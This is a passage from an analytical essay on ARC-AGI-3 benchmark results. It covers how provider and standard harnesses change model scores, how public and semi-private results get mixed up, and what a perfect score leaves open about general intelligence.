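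The Foundation originally justified a bare harness by arguing that people can play these games without special preparation, and that a generally intelligent system should not need task-specific help either. It had evidence that such help can lead testers to credit a model with work done by the people who built the harness. Researchers built harnesses using three public games and then tried them on the rest of the public set. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent. In another game, the same model scored 0 with or without the harness.

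However, this evidence concerns harnesses built for the suite, whereas OpenAI's two settings are general features of its products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers general settings fair if every customer can use them, nobody developed them for the test, and the tester reports both the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

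The provider's harness is better for comparing models with people. The human baseline comes from people in the testing centre, who remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, so a model that loses its reasoning after every move is at a disadvantage.

The standard harness is better for comparing models under identical conditions, but those conditions favor some models over others. Gemini 4 Argon scores 48 points lower with the standard harness than with its provider's, GPT-6.2 Astra 30 points lower, and Claude Fable 5.2 only 17 points lower. As a result, Fable is behind Astra with the providers' harnesses but ahead with the standard one, much as the choice of reference machine can change the order of two agents under Υ. The standard score partly measures how well a model can decide what to write down for later, which is a useful skill but a different one from learning a new game.

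Many teams go further and let the model write and run programs. Using one such system, PRO-LONG, Astra built a small set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third for the guards' patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, as in Tycho. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, they reached 98.98 percent on the public games. They replayed every game that scored below 80 with the stronger model and kept the better result, so the score somewhat overstates how well the models play a game when they first encounter it.

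Scores on the public games need particular caution because the Foundation made these games easier than the private ones and published a harness, a crammer in Dobrev's sense, that gets 100 percent on them by replaying human moves. Public and semi-private scores are also easy to mix up. The headline claim that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 compared Sol's 38.3 percent on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2 percent on the semi-private ones. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system, AVO, raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 percent. The 30 percent matches ARC Prize's score for the semi-private games, so the rise measures the effect of AVO only if the 100 percent comes from the same games.

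### What a perfect score leaves open

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but did not call the model generally intelligent. ARC Prize's games follow fixed rules without chance, have definite goals, and all use the same small grid, whereas the real world is open-ended. ARC Prize says it made clear at launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

This is logically correct. With nearly perfect scores on 55 games, sampling error is negligible, but only when estimating performance on games that this studio would make under these rules.

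The lack of chance may matter less as a limit than it appears. OpenAI cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ends. This is only one success, the card effects are written in English, and the model had probably read about the game's predecessor. It still shows that a model with a low score on ARC-AGI-3 could handle a new game involving chance.

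A more serious departure from Chollet's definition is that the score counts actions in the new game but leaves out what the model learned beforehand, although Chollet's formula has priors in the denominator. The Foundation tries to equalise priors by using only core knowledge. That works reasonably well for comparing people, but a language model has learned from far more text and code than anyone could read. It may also have been trained on similar games. The Foundation suspects that something similar happened with its earlier tests. When it gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as a grid of numbers, the model's reasoning referred to the colour that the suite assigns to each number, though the prompt had not mentioned these colours.

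A developer could have a model invent thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train on them. The trained model would be prepared for that whole family of games, but not necessarily for other unfamiliar ones. The private games are meant to differ from the public ones, which makes this harder but not impossible. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra does not test for such training. Models from three companies passed 97 percent within about ten weeks. That result would be equally likely if models in general had become better at exploring or if all three companies had prepared for the suite.

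Like Υ, the score also leaves out the computation used to choose each action. Because it measures action efficiency, a model that imagines a million moves before making one is counted as taking a single action. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, while the testers received about $13 per game plus $5 for each one they finished.

ARC Prize's caution about high scores should apply to low ones too. The Foundation meant its official leaderboard to help the public judge how close leading models are to human-level general intelligence, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games make the same demands on agents as real tasks do. If a score of half a percent is evidence of a wide gap, a score of 100 percent must be evidence that the gap has narrowed. GPT-5.6 Sol's result counts against the reply that the games test something necessary but not sufficient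 for general intelligence, which would make failing more informative than passing. The model scored 7.8 percent even though, according to OpenAI, it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem in mathematics, and much of its failure came from a harness that erased its thoughts.

A low score on an unfamiliar game may therefore mean that the agent lacks the ability being tested or that the test kept the agent from using it, an ambiguity Legg and Hutter described in tests of animals. ARC Prize's next suite, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and, according to Faisal, will test whether a system can come up with new ideas. It will be harder to score, because a program can check whether a player has finished a level more easily than it can check whether an idea is new.
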